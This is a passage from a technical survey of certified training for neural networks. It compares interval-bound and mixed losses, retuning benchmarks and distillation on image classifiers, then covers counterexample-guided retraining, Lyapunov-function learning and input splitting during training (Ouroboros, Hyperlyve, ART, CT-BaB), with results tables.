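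The more faithful loss therefore produced the more accurate network, but not the more certifiable one. The two totals differ by only 0.6 points, which is weak evidence that either is better overall. The choice of attack also suggests that a more faithful loss is not necessarily better. At 2/255, the attack could search out to a radius of 4.2/255, so it could find images outside the region that the verifier would check. The attack loss is then no longer even a lower bound on the worst-case loss, yet the method worked well.

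In practice, raising α makes the network easier to verify but steadily lowers its ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy can rise at first and then fall, because an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier also finds a proof. The best α depends on the verifier, since a weaker one needs a larger α.

### What the complete check adds over fast bounds

De Palma and colleagues certified their MTL-IBP networks with three levels of effort. In the table, "best fast bound" means either IBP or CROWN proved robustness without splitting. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet64 is a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

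| Data and radius | α | IBP alone | Best fast bound | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.0% | 51.4% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.4% | 10.9% | 12.1% |

The complete verifier adds almost 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and about one point at 8/255. At the larger radius, a network is verifiable only with a large α, and interval bounds then prove nearly everything that can be proved.

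Without the complete check, the mixed losses can give lower certified accuracy than older methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with fast bounds only. CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy at 54.0%, and interval training was second at 53.2%. The mixed losses MTL-IBP and SABR reached 50.1% and 46.3%. They had much higher ordinary accuracy, but they lead in certified accuracy on this benchmark only when the complete check is used.

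Müller and colleagues saw the same dependence when they varied λ. As the box shrank, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share that a branch-and-bound verifier could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when λ became very small. They suggest that the extra accuracy depends on complex interactions between neurons that fast bounds do not capture.

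### Retuning the older methods

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with results copied from earlier papers, which used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one library, CTBench, and tuned them all. They also corrected a batch normalisation mistake in some earlier programs, which rescaled activations by different averages for the attack and for the ordinary loss, so that the two losses in effect belonged to slightly different networks. Many published settings also overfitted the training data, and Mao's team reduced this overfitting by penalising large weights more strongly.

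Almost every method improved, and the older ones often improved the most. On digits at radius 0.3, the best newer method's lead over interval training shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points of certified accuracy.

CTBench still reports a single network per method, and tuning mainly for certified accuracy can hide a loss of ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, which is the set of networks that no other network beats on both measures. Their procedure has four steps:

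1. Define a wide range of settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the strength of the attack, and α or λ.
2. Train a network with one combination of settings, and measure its ordinary accuracy and the certified accuracy that fast bounds can prove.
3. Use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination. Repeat for 100 networks, and run the whole search three times with different random seeds.
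4. Run α,β-CROWN on the networks on the resulting front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search excludes extreme networks. At 2/255, for example, it keeps only networks with at least 60% ordinary accuracy and at least 40% certified accuracy.

The table compares results from earlier papers, CTBench and the new search. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks from each front, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

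| Data and radius | Method | Earlier papers | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
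| | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

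At the two smaller radii, the mixed losses are better, and only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined front of all methods. SABR tends to do better when ordinary accuracy matters more. Its other listed network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy, and the one for Tiny ImageNet has 42.1% and 27.4%. MTL-IBP gives the highest certified accuracy, although its lead over SABR on CIFAR-10 is only 0.1 points. That lead is not meaningful because Kaulen's team trained each combination only once during the search, and repeated training gave standard deviations of up to half a point.

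CROWN-IBP changed the most on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 9.3 points below MTL-IBP's in the earlier papers and is 3.6 points below in the new search. Gowal's gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound loss partly explains the change. Later researchers dropped this shift as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it to be one of the most influential settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

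#### The stall at 8/255

At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Tuned interval training certifies as many images as any of the newer losses, though the newer losses improve ordinary accuracy by about three points. Gowal's team certified 32.0% of images at this radius in 2018, and the best figure in the table is 35.4%. Over the same period, the best result at 2/255 rose from 50.0% to 64.5%.

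The methods may be failing on the same images. For digits at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted, for each test image, how many of six methods produced a network that the verifier could certify. All six failed on 452 of the 10,000 images, but if their failures were independent, there would be practically no such images. They report similar patterns on other data. If some images are hard for every interval-based method, switching methods will not help much.

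The stall applies to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds and does not show that 35% is a limit for all networks. De Palma and colleagues cite SortNet, whose architecture restricts how much a small input change can alter the output. At 8/255, it reaches 40.4% certified accuracy with 54.8% ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.9%, much lower than with the mixed losses.

#### Tuning on the test set

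All the figures in the last table probably overestimate performance on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing settings. At 2/255, every front from the repeated searches was strictly worse on the test images than the front tuned on them, and at 8/255 almost every front was. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance. Some of the gap could come from training on fewer images, if the held-out fifth was also left out of the final training.

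How much test-set tuning inflates results probably depends on how many settings one tunes. De Palma and colleagues tuned only α on held-out images, then retrained on the full training set. Their CC-IBP network at 2/255 certified 63.7% of the test images, compared with 63.8% when they tuned α on the test set. But they had already tuned their other settings on the test set, so this experiment understates the problem. A search over a dozen settings and 300 networks has many more chances to find a network that scores well by luck.

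### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Attack-trained networks are hard to certify, but they can help to train networks that are not. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher has the same architecture and trains on attacks alone. The student trains with CC-IBP plus an extra term:

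loss = CC-IBP loss + β · Σᵢ (largest squared distance between student feature i and teacher feature i)

The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The teacher's features come from the unaltered image. The student's features cover a range calculated by mixing their values on the attacked image with their interval bounds, using the same α as in CC-IBP. The extra term therefore trains the student to keep its features close to the teacher's even when the image changes.

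| Data and radius | CC-IBP | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 / 63.5 | 81.6 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 55.2 / 35.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 / 26.5 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4 / 13.6 | 28.6 / 14.1 |

These results are averages over six training runs, so they are more reliable than single-run results. The gains are statistically significant except for certified accuracy at 8/255, where progress remains stalled. Similar extra terms raised the ordinary accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP at the two smaller radii but brought no significant gain at 8/255.

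The student is much easier to verify than its teacher. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for a student and 1.2% for its teacher. The student was less accurate on unaltered images, at 81.6% compared with the teacher's 88.2%. The teacher's robustness to attacks matters, since ordinary networks were worse teachers.

Distillation and careful tuning have so far produced similar results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the distilled network has an accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 82.0% and 64.1% for Kaulen's retuned SABR network. On Tiny ImageNet, the distilled network is more accurate than the retuned MTL-IBP network, but its certified accuracy is about three points lower. It is unclear whether using both methods together would give a larger gain. One network in the 2026 verification competition has a higher certified accuracy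 at 2/255, 66.0%.

### The case for cheap verification

The complete check can take a lot of computing. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the ten MTL-IBP networks on their front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours for eleven SABR networks. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and most of the same networks stayed on the fronts. This is a six- to sevenfold reduction, although they describe it as more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds to obtain nearly the same fronts, which cut the total time by about half.

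They conclude that researchers should train networks that take little compute to verify, rather than keep raising time limits to certify a few more images. They argue that long limits restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters and do little to show which training method is better.

The second reason supports shorter time limits more than it supports giving up the complete check, because even a 100-second branch-and-bound run is far more thorough than a fast bound. Kaulen and colleagues compared how fast bounds and the complete verifier rank the networks on each front. At 8/255 the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 1, so fast bounds are nearly sufficient there. For MTL-IBP at 2/255 it was only 0.33 over ten networks. A researcher who relied on fast bounds in that case could easily choose the wrong network, and would also lose the 12 points that the complete check adds.

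The case for fast verification is stronger when a system has to certify each new image as it arrives. Verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks took an average of 47 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, whereas computing an interval bound takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

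## Retraining on counterexamples found by the verifier

An image classifier can fail the complete check on a third of its test images and still be useful, because each image has its own property. A drone controller usually has to satisfy one property over one large region, so a single counterexample means it has failed. Designers of such networks therefore run the verifier repeatedly during development and train on the counterexamples it finds. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) traces this loop for neural networks to NeVer, a tool that Pulina and Tacchella described in 2011. The loop is usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a name that comes from research on generating programs automatically.

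### The loop as an algorithm

As before, J(θ) is the loss on the ordinary data and v(θ, x) is the violation. The loop keeps a list C of counterexamples, which starts empty.

1. Train the network to lower J(θ) while keeping v(θ, x) at or below zero for every x in C.
2. Freeze the weights and run the verifier on the whole region X.
3. If the verifier proves the property, stop and return the network.
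4. If it finds a counterexample, add it to C and go back to step 1.
5. If time runs out, stop without a result.

The property imposes one constraint for every input in X, which is infinitely many. Step 1 uses only the constraints in C. Most systems turn these into a penalty and minimise

J(θ) + λ · Σ max(0, v(θ, x)), summed over x in C

In the running example, suppose training on the data stops too early, at w = 2. The verifier returns x = 1, where the output is 2. The penalty for that input is max(0, w − 1.5), whose slope in w is 1. Five gradient steps of size 0.1 on the penalty alone reduce w to 1.5, where the penalty reaches zero. The verifier now proves the property and the loop ends. If the loss also includes J, training continues to w = 1.2.

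Stopping exactly at the limit can cause trouble, because a solver with a tolerance, such as dReal, may still return x = 1. The penalty no longer has a slope there, so adding x = 1 to the list again changes nothing, and the loop repeats until time runs out. A margin avoids this. With the penalty max(0, w − 1.4), for example, training would continue to 1.4. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a smooth penalty instead:

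φ(v) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βv)), with β = 8

Its slope is 1/2 at v = 0 and shrinks gradually as v becomes more negative, so an input that barely satisfies the property still influences training.

### Choosing counterexamples

The loop can try a fast attack first and call the verifier only when the attack finds nothing, as α,β-CROWN does within a single check. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) tested this on a digit classifier in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. Their attack was about ten times as fast as their verifier, sometimes found larger violations, and shortened the repair considerably. But the verifier often found further counterexamples after the attack had failed, so it had to run several times before it could prove the property.

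Wei and colleagues use an even simpler filter, which they call early rejection. Before calling the verifier, their program runs the new network on the old counterexamples. If the network still fails on them, it goes straight back to training.

A verifier can stop at the first counterexample or keep searching for the input with the largest violation. Boetius and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 repair tasks for digit classifiers and 34 for ACAS Xu networks, among others. Training on the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds, but finding it took so long that stopping at the first one was faster overall in most of these cases.

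One call to the verifier can also return many counterexamples. A network often violates its property in several places, and fixing one violation may not fix the others. Wei's team modified a verifier to continue past the first failure and return counterexamples from different parts of the region. Their program then samples more points around each counterexample, so the training data include both allowed and forbidden cases near the boundary.

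### Old data and old weights

A single counterexample has little effect if the loss averages it with a large data set. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that the data favoured an unsafe weight, w = 1.8. With inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], the mean squared error is (w − 1.8)²/3. If m copies of the counterexample x = 1 each count as much as one of 1,000 data points, training minimises

(w − 1.8)²/3 + (m/1000) · max(0, w − 1.5)

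With m copies of the counterexample, for m up to 200, the minimum is at w = 1.8 − 0.0015m. One copy lowers w to 1.7985, and 200 copies lower it to 1.5. Sampling around the counterexamples has a similar effect to adding copies, and Wei and colleagues value being able to set the share of training data that comes from the property. SpecRepair, which Boetius's team used for most of its experiments, trains with the counterexamples as constraints.

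Systems generally keep the old counterexamples, because a network trained only on the newest counterexample may violate the property again at an earlier one. Yarbrough and colleagues also add new random points from the region in every round.

Retraining usually continues from the current weights, since one counterexample often requires only a small change. Once a network satisfies almost every requirement, Wei's program also freezes the early layers, so that training adjusts only the later ones. Starting again from random weights would repeat all the ordinary training in every round, but it might help if the current weights are stuck in a poor local minimum.

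### Learning a controller and its proof together

The loop became popular in control theory because a Lyapunov function is hard to find by hand but easy to state as a list of conditions. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V at the same time. Their systems run in continuous time, where the state changes at a rate F(x) that depends on the controller. V then changes at the rate

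V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x)

which has to be negative everywhere except at the resting point. The training loss, called the Lyapunov risk, penalises violations of the three conditions at N sampled states:

V(0)² + (1/N) · Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))]

The solver dReal then searches for a state outside a tiny ball around the resting point where V is not positive or V̇ is not negative. Any state it returns is added to the sample. Because of dReal's tolerance, some of these states may not be real violations. Chang and colleagues point out that such states cannot make the final proof wrong, because they serve only as extra samples.

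The Lyapunov risk is also zero when V is zero everywhere, which is a useless solution. The solver would reject that V, but every counterexample would have zero loss, so training could not improve on it. In practice, V starts as a random network, and the method can add a term that rewards larger values of V. Chang's team introduced this term to enlarge the region of attraction.

The controller starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical design that treats the system as linear near its resting point, because starting from random weights does not work well enough. On tasks such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot, the learned controllers had much larger proved regions of attraction than the classical methods did.

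Fossil turned the same idea into a general tool. The second version, *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), can also prove that a system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe set and then stays in the goal. The user picks a small network and one of three solvers, Z3, dReal or CVC5. One example in the manual uses five hidden units and 1,000 sampled states. If the tool also has to learn a controller, it uses a separate loss that rewards motion towards the origin and does not depend on V.

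### Ouroboros and networks inside computer systems

Wei's system, Ouroboros, trains networks that replace parts of databases and operating systems. One is a database index, which uses a record's key to predict where the record is stored. The prediction must be within 1,000 positions of the correct one, even for keys that are not in the database. If a missing key lies between two stored keys, its correct position lies between their positions, so Ouroboros can label each counterexample correctly. When all that is known about an output is that it must stay below 10, Ouroboros uses the penalty max(f(x) − 10, 0) instead of a label.

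Two of the other networks must be monotonic. For example, the predicted delay of a storage device must not fall when its queue grows. This property compares pairs of inputs, so the verifier bounds the network's slope and checks that it never has the wrong sign. The Bloom filter, which tests whether an item belongs to a set, may violate its property on a small share of inputs.

The table compares ordinary training, a basic loop that adds plain counterexamples, and Ouroboros. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 600. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary test data before and after enforcing the property.

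| Network | Ordinary training | Basic loop | Ouroboros | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 34 | 47 | 47 | not compared |
| Memory manager | 5 | 175 | 25 | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| Query size estimate | 19 | 114 | 43 | 88.9% → 88.0% |
| Storage delay | 3 | 90 | 47 | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| Bloom filter | 1 | over 600 | 474 | 99.9% → 99.5% |

Most of the speed-up comes from the extra counterexamples and the samples around them. These alone cut the time for the memory manager from 175 seconds to 14. Adding early rejection raised the time to 25 seconds. Early rejection clearly helped only with the Bloom filter, where verification takes longer.

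Enforcing the properties hardly changed accuracy, and two networks improved. Wei and colleagues attribute the better delay predictions to the rule, which is true of storage devices. A verified network can still be worse than a conventional method. The verified Bloom filter wrongly accepts 2.2% of items, compared with 56.2% for the unverified network, but a conventional Bloom filter wrongly accepts 2.0%, uses a sixth of the memory and answers a single request about 28 times as fast.

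Wei's team also tried training on a loss computed from a verifier's bounds. For an index with 145,000 keys, the counterexample loop produced a verified network in four hours, while training on the bound-based loss had not produced one after 24 hours. This is a single comparison, and counterexamples are especially easy to collect for a network with only one input.

### Hyperlyve and exact enumeration

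Hyperlyve, which a team at Purdue University published in November 2026, combines the loop with an exact list of the network's linear pieces. It learns a Lyapunov function V for a system whose controller already exists, and V is a ReLU network. The verifier divides the state space into regions on which V is linear and checks each region separately:

- V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at every corner, because a linear function has its minimum at a corner. The resting point, where V must be zero, is itself a corner.
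- The gradient of V is a constant vector c in the region, so the decrease condition becomes c·F(x) < 0. Only F can be nonlinear here, and branch and bound handles it.

The network from the running example, with w = 1, is a Lyapunov function for the system whose state changes at the rate F(x) = −x. Its gradient is 1 in the region where x is positive, so V̇ = −x there, and −1 in the region where x is negative, so V̇ = x. V̇ is negative in both regions, so V decreases over time from every state except zero.

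Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every region that fails verification. If a counterexample violates the decrease condition, a local search moves it to a nearby point with a larger violation. All the counterexamples are then added to the training data.

#### Speed of enumeration

Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve lists a network's regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from a single comparison, on an ACAS Xu network with 39,835 regions, which took Hyperlyve 8.0 seconds and a tool called Relucent 1,212. Another competitor, RPM, took 350 seconds, 44 times as long as Hyperlyve. On three of the eight test networks, one of the competitors was faster than Hyperlyve, by less than two seconds each time. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on large networks. It listed 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while both competitors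 reached the one-hour limit.

#### Time to find a Lyapunov function

The next table gives the average time in seconds for the whole loop, again with a limit of one hour. Yarbrough's team ran both tools. The epidemic model describes an infection spreading between connected groups, with one dimension per group.

| System | Dimensions | Fossil 2.0 | Hyperlyve | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, small box | 2 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 73 |
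| Polynomial system, larger box | 2 | over 3,600 | 19 | 246 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 11 | 37 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 3,600 | 43 | 10,868 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | over 3,600 | 3,194 | 3,010 |
| Epidemic | 3 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 85 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 112 | 10.3 | 46 |
| Epidemic | 7 | 642 | 13 | 131 |
| Epidemic | 10 | over 3,600 | 77 | 107 |

The number of regions seems to affect running time more than the number of dimensions does. Ten dimensions is a lot for an exact method, but the ten-dimensional function has only 24 hidden units and 107 regions, and the four-dimensional robot arm took 41 times as long. The averages leave out unsuccessful runs. Fossil can also learn a controller, which Hyperlyve cannot yet do.

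#### The last counterexample

In Hyperlyve's experiments, counterexamples became harder to find as training progressed. An early candidate for the Lorenz system failed in 221 regions, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Hyperlyve each found a first counterexample in about two seconds. A later candidate failed in only one region, and finding a counterexample took Hyperlyve 2.7 seconds, Vibecheck 8.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN 47 seconds. For the robot arm, the number of failures fell from 545 to one. Hyperlyve found the last one in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck did not find it within an hour. Attacks are therefore most useful in the early rounds, and exact search matters more as violations become rare.

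Yarbrough and colleagues argue that collecting so many counterexamples improves training. This is plausible, but they did not compare it with collecting a single counterexample per round. Wei's results for the memory manager are better evidence.

### Does the loop have to end?

Boetius and colleagues analyse the loop as a method for robust optimisation, which means minimising a loss subject to constraints that must hold for every value in a set. If step 1 finds a minimum and the loop ends, the weights it returns are at least locally optimal for the full problem. This is because training in step 1 uses only some of the constraints, so its solution is at least as good as any nearby one that satisfies them all. If that solution itself satisfies every constraint, no nearby solution to the full problem can be better. The loop therefore loses no more accuracy than the property requires, at least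 near the final weights.

Whether the loop must end depends on the model, the region and the choice of counterexample.

| Model | Input region | Counterexample | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
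| Any of these | Any | First one found | No |

Both positive results assume that the property is a linear condition on the output. For a linear model, the largest violation then occurs at a corner of the region. Once a corner is on the list, retraining ensures that the model satisfies the property there, so any later counterexample must be a different corner. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so the loop ends after at most that many counterexamples. The same argument works for a single neuron, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

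#### Counterexamples that close in on the wrong point

If the verifier may return any counterexample, the loop can run forever even for a linear model with one weight, as the running example shows. Suppose J rewards keeping w as close as possible to its original value of 2, and the verifier first returns x = 0.8. The smallest repair lowers w to 1.875. The verifier then returns 0.85, 0.875 and so on, halving the distance to 0.9 each time. Every repair removes the latest counterexample, but w never falls below 1.667, and the property requires 1.5. A verifier that returned the worst input, x = 1, would end the loop after one repair.

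Ordinary training is less likely to get stuck in this way because its steps overshoot. With steps of size 0.1 on the penalty, every round lowers w by at least 0.075, so retraining in the example ends within seven rounds whatever the verifier returns. This may partly explain why Boetius's team saw no practical harm from stopping at the first counterexample.

#### Violations that move away

If the input region is unbounded, retraining is not guaranteed to end, even when the verifier finds the worst counterexamples. Boetius's team constructed a small ReLU network in which training adjusts only one weight, θ. For x ≥ −2 and θ ≥ 0, its two outputs are max(0, 2 − θ) and max(0, θ − 2 − x), and the property requires their sum to be at least 1 for every real x. The training loss J is the first output, so it is smallest when θ is at least 2.

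At θ = 2 the sum is 0 at x = 0, so x = 0 is a worst counterexample. Raising θ to 3 fixes the violation there but makes the sum 0 at x = 1. Raising θ to 4 moves the violation to x = 2, and retraining can continue this way forever. Setting θ to 1 would satisfy the property everywhere, but J would be higher, and no finite list of counterexamples forces training to set θ to 1. If x could not exceed 10, retraining would end at θ = 13.

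Safety properties almost always have bounded regions, so this example does not show whether the loop ends in practice. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop ends for neural networks on bounded regions nor construct an example where it does not. A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, so the verifier can return only finitely many inputs, and the loop would have to end if every repair preserved all earlier repairs. But five 32-bit inputs allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so this argument gives no useful limit on the number of repairs.

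#### When retraining itself fails

These results all assume that step 1 succeeds, and in practice it often does not. Boetius's team tested this on 100 linear models from database indexes, each with a single input. Such a model satisfies its property on an interval if it does so at both ends, so they could write down every constraint in advance and solve the problem exactly by quadratic programming. With an error limit of 100 positions, this produced 72 models that satisfied their properties, compared with 58 for the SpecRepair loop and 30 for a 2021 version of Ouroboros.

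Quadratic programming is exact, so the other 28 models probably have no safe weights for a loop to find. When a loop times out, the designer cannot tell whether the property is impossible for that network or training failed to satisfy it. With a looser limit of 150 positions, the three methods succeeded on 97, 94 and 77 models.

### Networks that are hard to verify

The loop can also fail because the verifier returns "unknown". Penalizing counterexamples, like attack training, does nothing to make a network easy to verify. Li and colleagues name this and the need for carefully designed starting weights as main weaknesses of the method.

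One remedy is to build part of the property into the network, which leaves less to learn and verify. *PolarNet* (2026) lists several designs in which V is positive by construction, and adds one in which V can have only one critical point, so it has no false minimum where its slope is zero. Hyperlyve sets the biases of the first layer to zero, so all of that layer's fold lines pass through the resting point. After each round of training, it also shifts the output so that V is exactly zero there. Yarbrough and colleagues found that training with the fixed biases converged faster and more reliably.

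Another option is to require V to decrease on only part of a box, since it rarely decreases over the whole box. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses the loop only to obtain a working controller and a first candidate for V over the full region. A second stage trains for the decrease condition on a level set of V and tries to enlarge that set.

Neither remedy tightens the verifier's bounds during training. Li and colleagues recommend adding those bounds to the loss and keeping the counterexamples as a supplement. In one simulated quadrotor task, the resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

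## Splitting the input region during training

A verifier's bound over a controller's whole state space is usually too loose to train on. The running example has the same problem on a small scale. Its interval bound is 2w, and a strong enough penalty on that bound pushes w down to 0.75. Training can split the interval at x = 0, as a verifier does, which tightens the bound to w. The penalty on each half is then max(0, w − 1.5), which is zero at w = 1.2, so training keeps this weight, which fits the data best.

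The cut does not have to be exactly at 0. A piece [−a, b] that contains 0 has an interval bound of w·(a + b), which is w times its width. Once that piece is at most 1 wide, no piece has a bound above w, so the largest bound equals the true maximum.

In larger networks the gap usually closes gradually. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for its certificates, the bound loss at fixed weights tends to zero as the pieces shrink, provided those weights satisfy every condition strictly and the bounds approach the true values. But cutting every input range finely soon produces too many pieces, so training methods concentrate their cuts where the current bounds fail.

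### ART

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, described an early method of this kind. Its correctness loss measures how far an output is from the allowed set Y. For a single linear inequality this is an ordinary distance, and ART takes the larger distance for "and" and the smaller one for "or". On each piece of the input region, linear bounds give a set that is certain to contain every output. ART finds the largest distance in that set and adds up the results:

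L(θ) = Σᵢ max { dist(y, Y) : y in the output set of piece i }

As with other bound losses, a training loss of zero proves the property. No term is negative, so when the loss is zero every piece must pass (ties aside), and the pieces cover X.

Their worked example is a network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object, given the object's speed and angle. "Report" must have the higher score whenever the object is ahead and not moving away. With the initial weights, interval bounds show only that the score for "ignore" exceeds the score for "report" by at most 11.875. Halving both input ranges gives four pieces, and the largest bound among them is 9.125. The true maximum is 6.375, so one round of cuts halves the error in the bound. In their run, the loss reached zero after 11 iterations, with the input region split into 76 pieces.

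Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the correctness loss on the pieces and the ordinary loss on the data. Stop if the first is zero and the second is low enough.
2. Move the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.
3. Select the k pieces with the largest correctness loss (up to 200 in the experiments).
4. Cut each of these in half along one input. ART multiplies the slope of the loss in each input by the width of that input's range, and cuts where the product is largest.

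Lin's team tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which were known to violate at least one of their safety rules. The original training data are not public, so the team drew 15,000 random inputs and labelled them with the original networks' outputs. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the original network, including any mistakes.

ART produced a provably safe network in every case, with a mean accuracy of about 96%. Without splitting, it still succeeded for 94% of the unsafe networks and eight of the nine safe ones, with a mean accuracy of about 94%. Most of the benefit on ACAS Xu thus came from training on bounds rather than from splitting. Splitting raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds, though.

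Splitting made more difference on a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide. It has six inputs and 500 properties, each about a small region around one data point. ART proved 481 of the properties and reached 96.8% accuracy with splitting, compared with 420 properties and 86.3% accuracy without it. An existing network satisfied only 328 of the properties but was 99.9% accurate.

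Lin and colleagues also retrained eight of the ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from a verifier. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because the results were no longer improving. Most of the networks were still unsafe at that point. The test was small, and Wei and colleagues later had much better results with counterexamples on other networks.

On the collision task, ART's loss got stuck above zero, which left 19 properties unproved. ART has no other way to prove them, because it relies on the training bounds for the whole proof. A complete verifier could have split the remaining pieces further.

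### CT-BaB

Shi and colleagues add this final check in CT-BaB, short for certified training with branch-and-bound. They use it to train a controller together with a Lyapunov function. Their g(x), described earlier, is zero or negative exactly when the Lyapunov condition holds at the state x. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the state space into a grid of boxes, roughly as many as fit in one training batch of 30,000.
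2. For each box Bᵢ, compute a linear upper bound ḡ(Bᵢ) on g. Also run a ten-step attack inside the box to find a state xᵢ where g is high.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss given below.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box with a positive bound in half. The two halves replace it in the training data.
5. After at most 15,000 weight updates, freeze the network and run α,β-CROWN, starting from the final boxes.

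The boxes never overlap, and together they always cover the whole state space. With n boxes, the loss is

L = (1/n) · Σ [ max(0, ḡ(Bᵢ) + ε) + λ · max(0, g(xᵢ) + ε) ] + L_extra

The first term is the bound loss and the second is the attack loss. L_extra is the size term that keeps the region of attraction from shrinking to almost nothing. The margin ε is 0.0001, so training continues until the bounds are slightly below zero.

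Shi and colleagues include the attack loss to remove most counterexamples quickly, so that the bound loss can be used mainly to make the network provable. But they set the attack loss's weight, λ, to only 0.0001. Since g(xᵢ) cannot exceed ḡ(Bᵢ), the bound loss is at least as large as the attack loss wherever the attack loss is positive, and its weight is 10,000 times as large. The attack loss therefore probably has little effect, and they do not report a run without it.

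#### Choosing where to cut

CT-BaB tries every input before it cuts a box. It computes the loss of the two halves that each possible cut would produce, and chooses the input j that minimises

L(lower half along j) + L(upper half along j)

Suppose the running example had a second input y that the network ignored. At w = 1.2, cutting along y leaves the interval bound at 2.4 on both halves, so their penalties add up to 1.8. Cutting along x brings both penalties to zero, so the rule cuts along x. A rule that always cut the longest side could waste many cuts on y.

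With eight inputs, the rule requires bounds for 16 half-boxes per cut. Shi and colleagues report that this only slightly increases training time, because most boxes soon pass and need no further cuts. If a box that has passed fails again after the weights change, CT-BaB cuts it too.

#### Reusing the boxes in the final check

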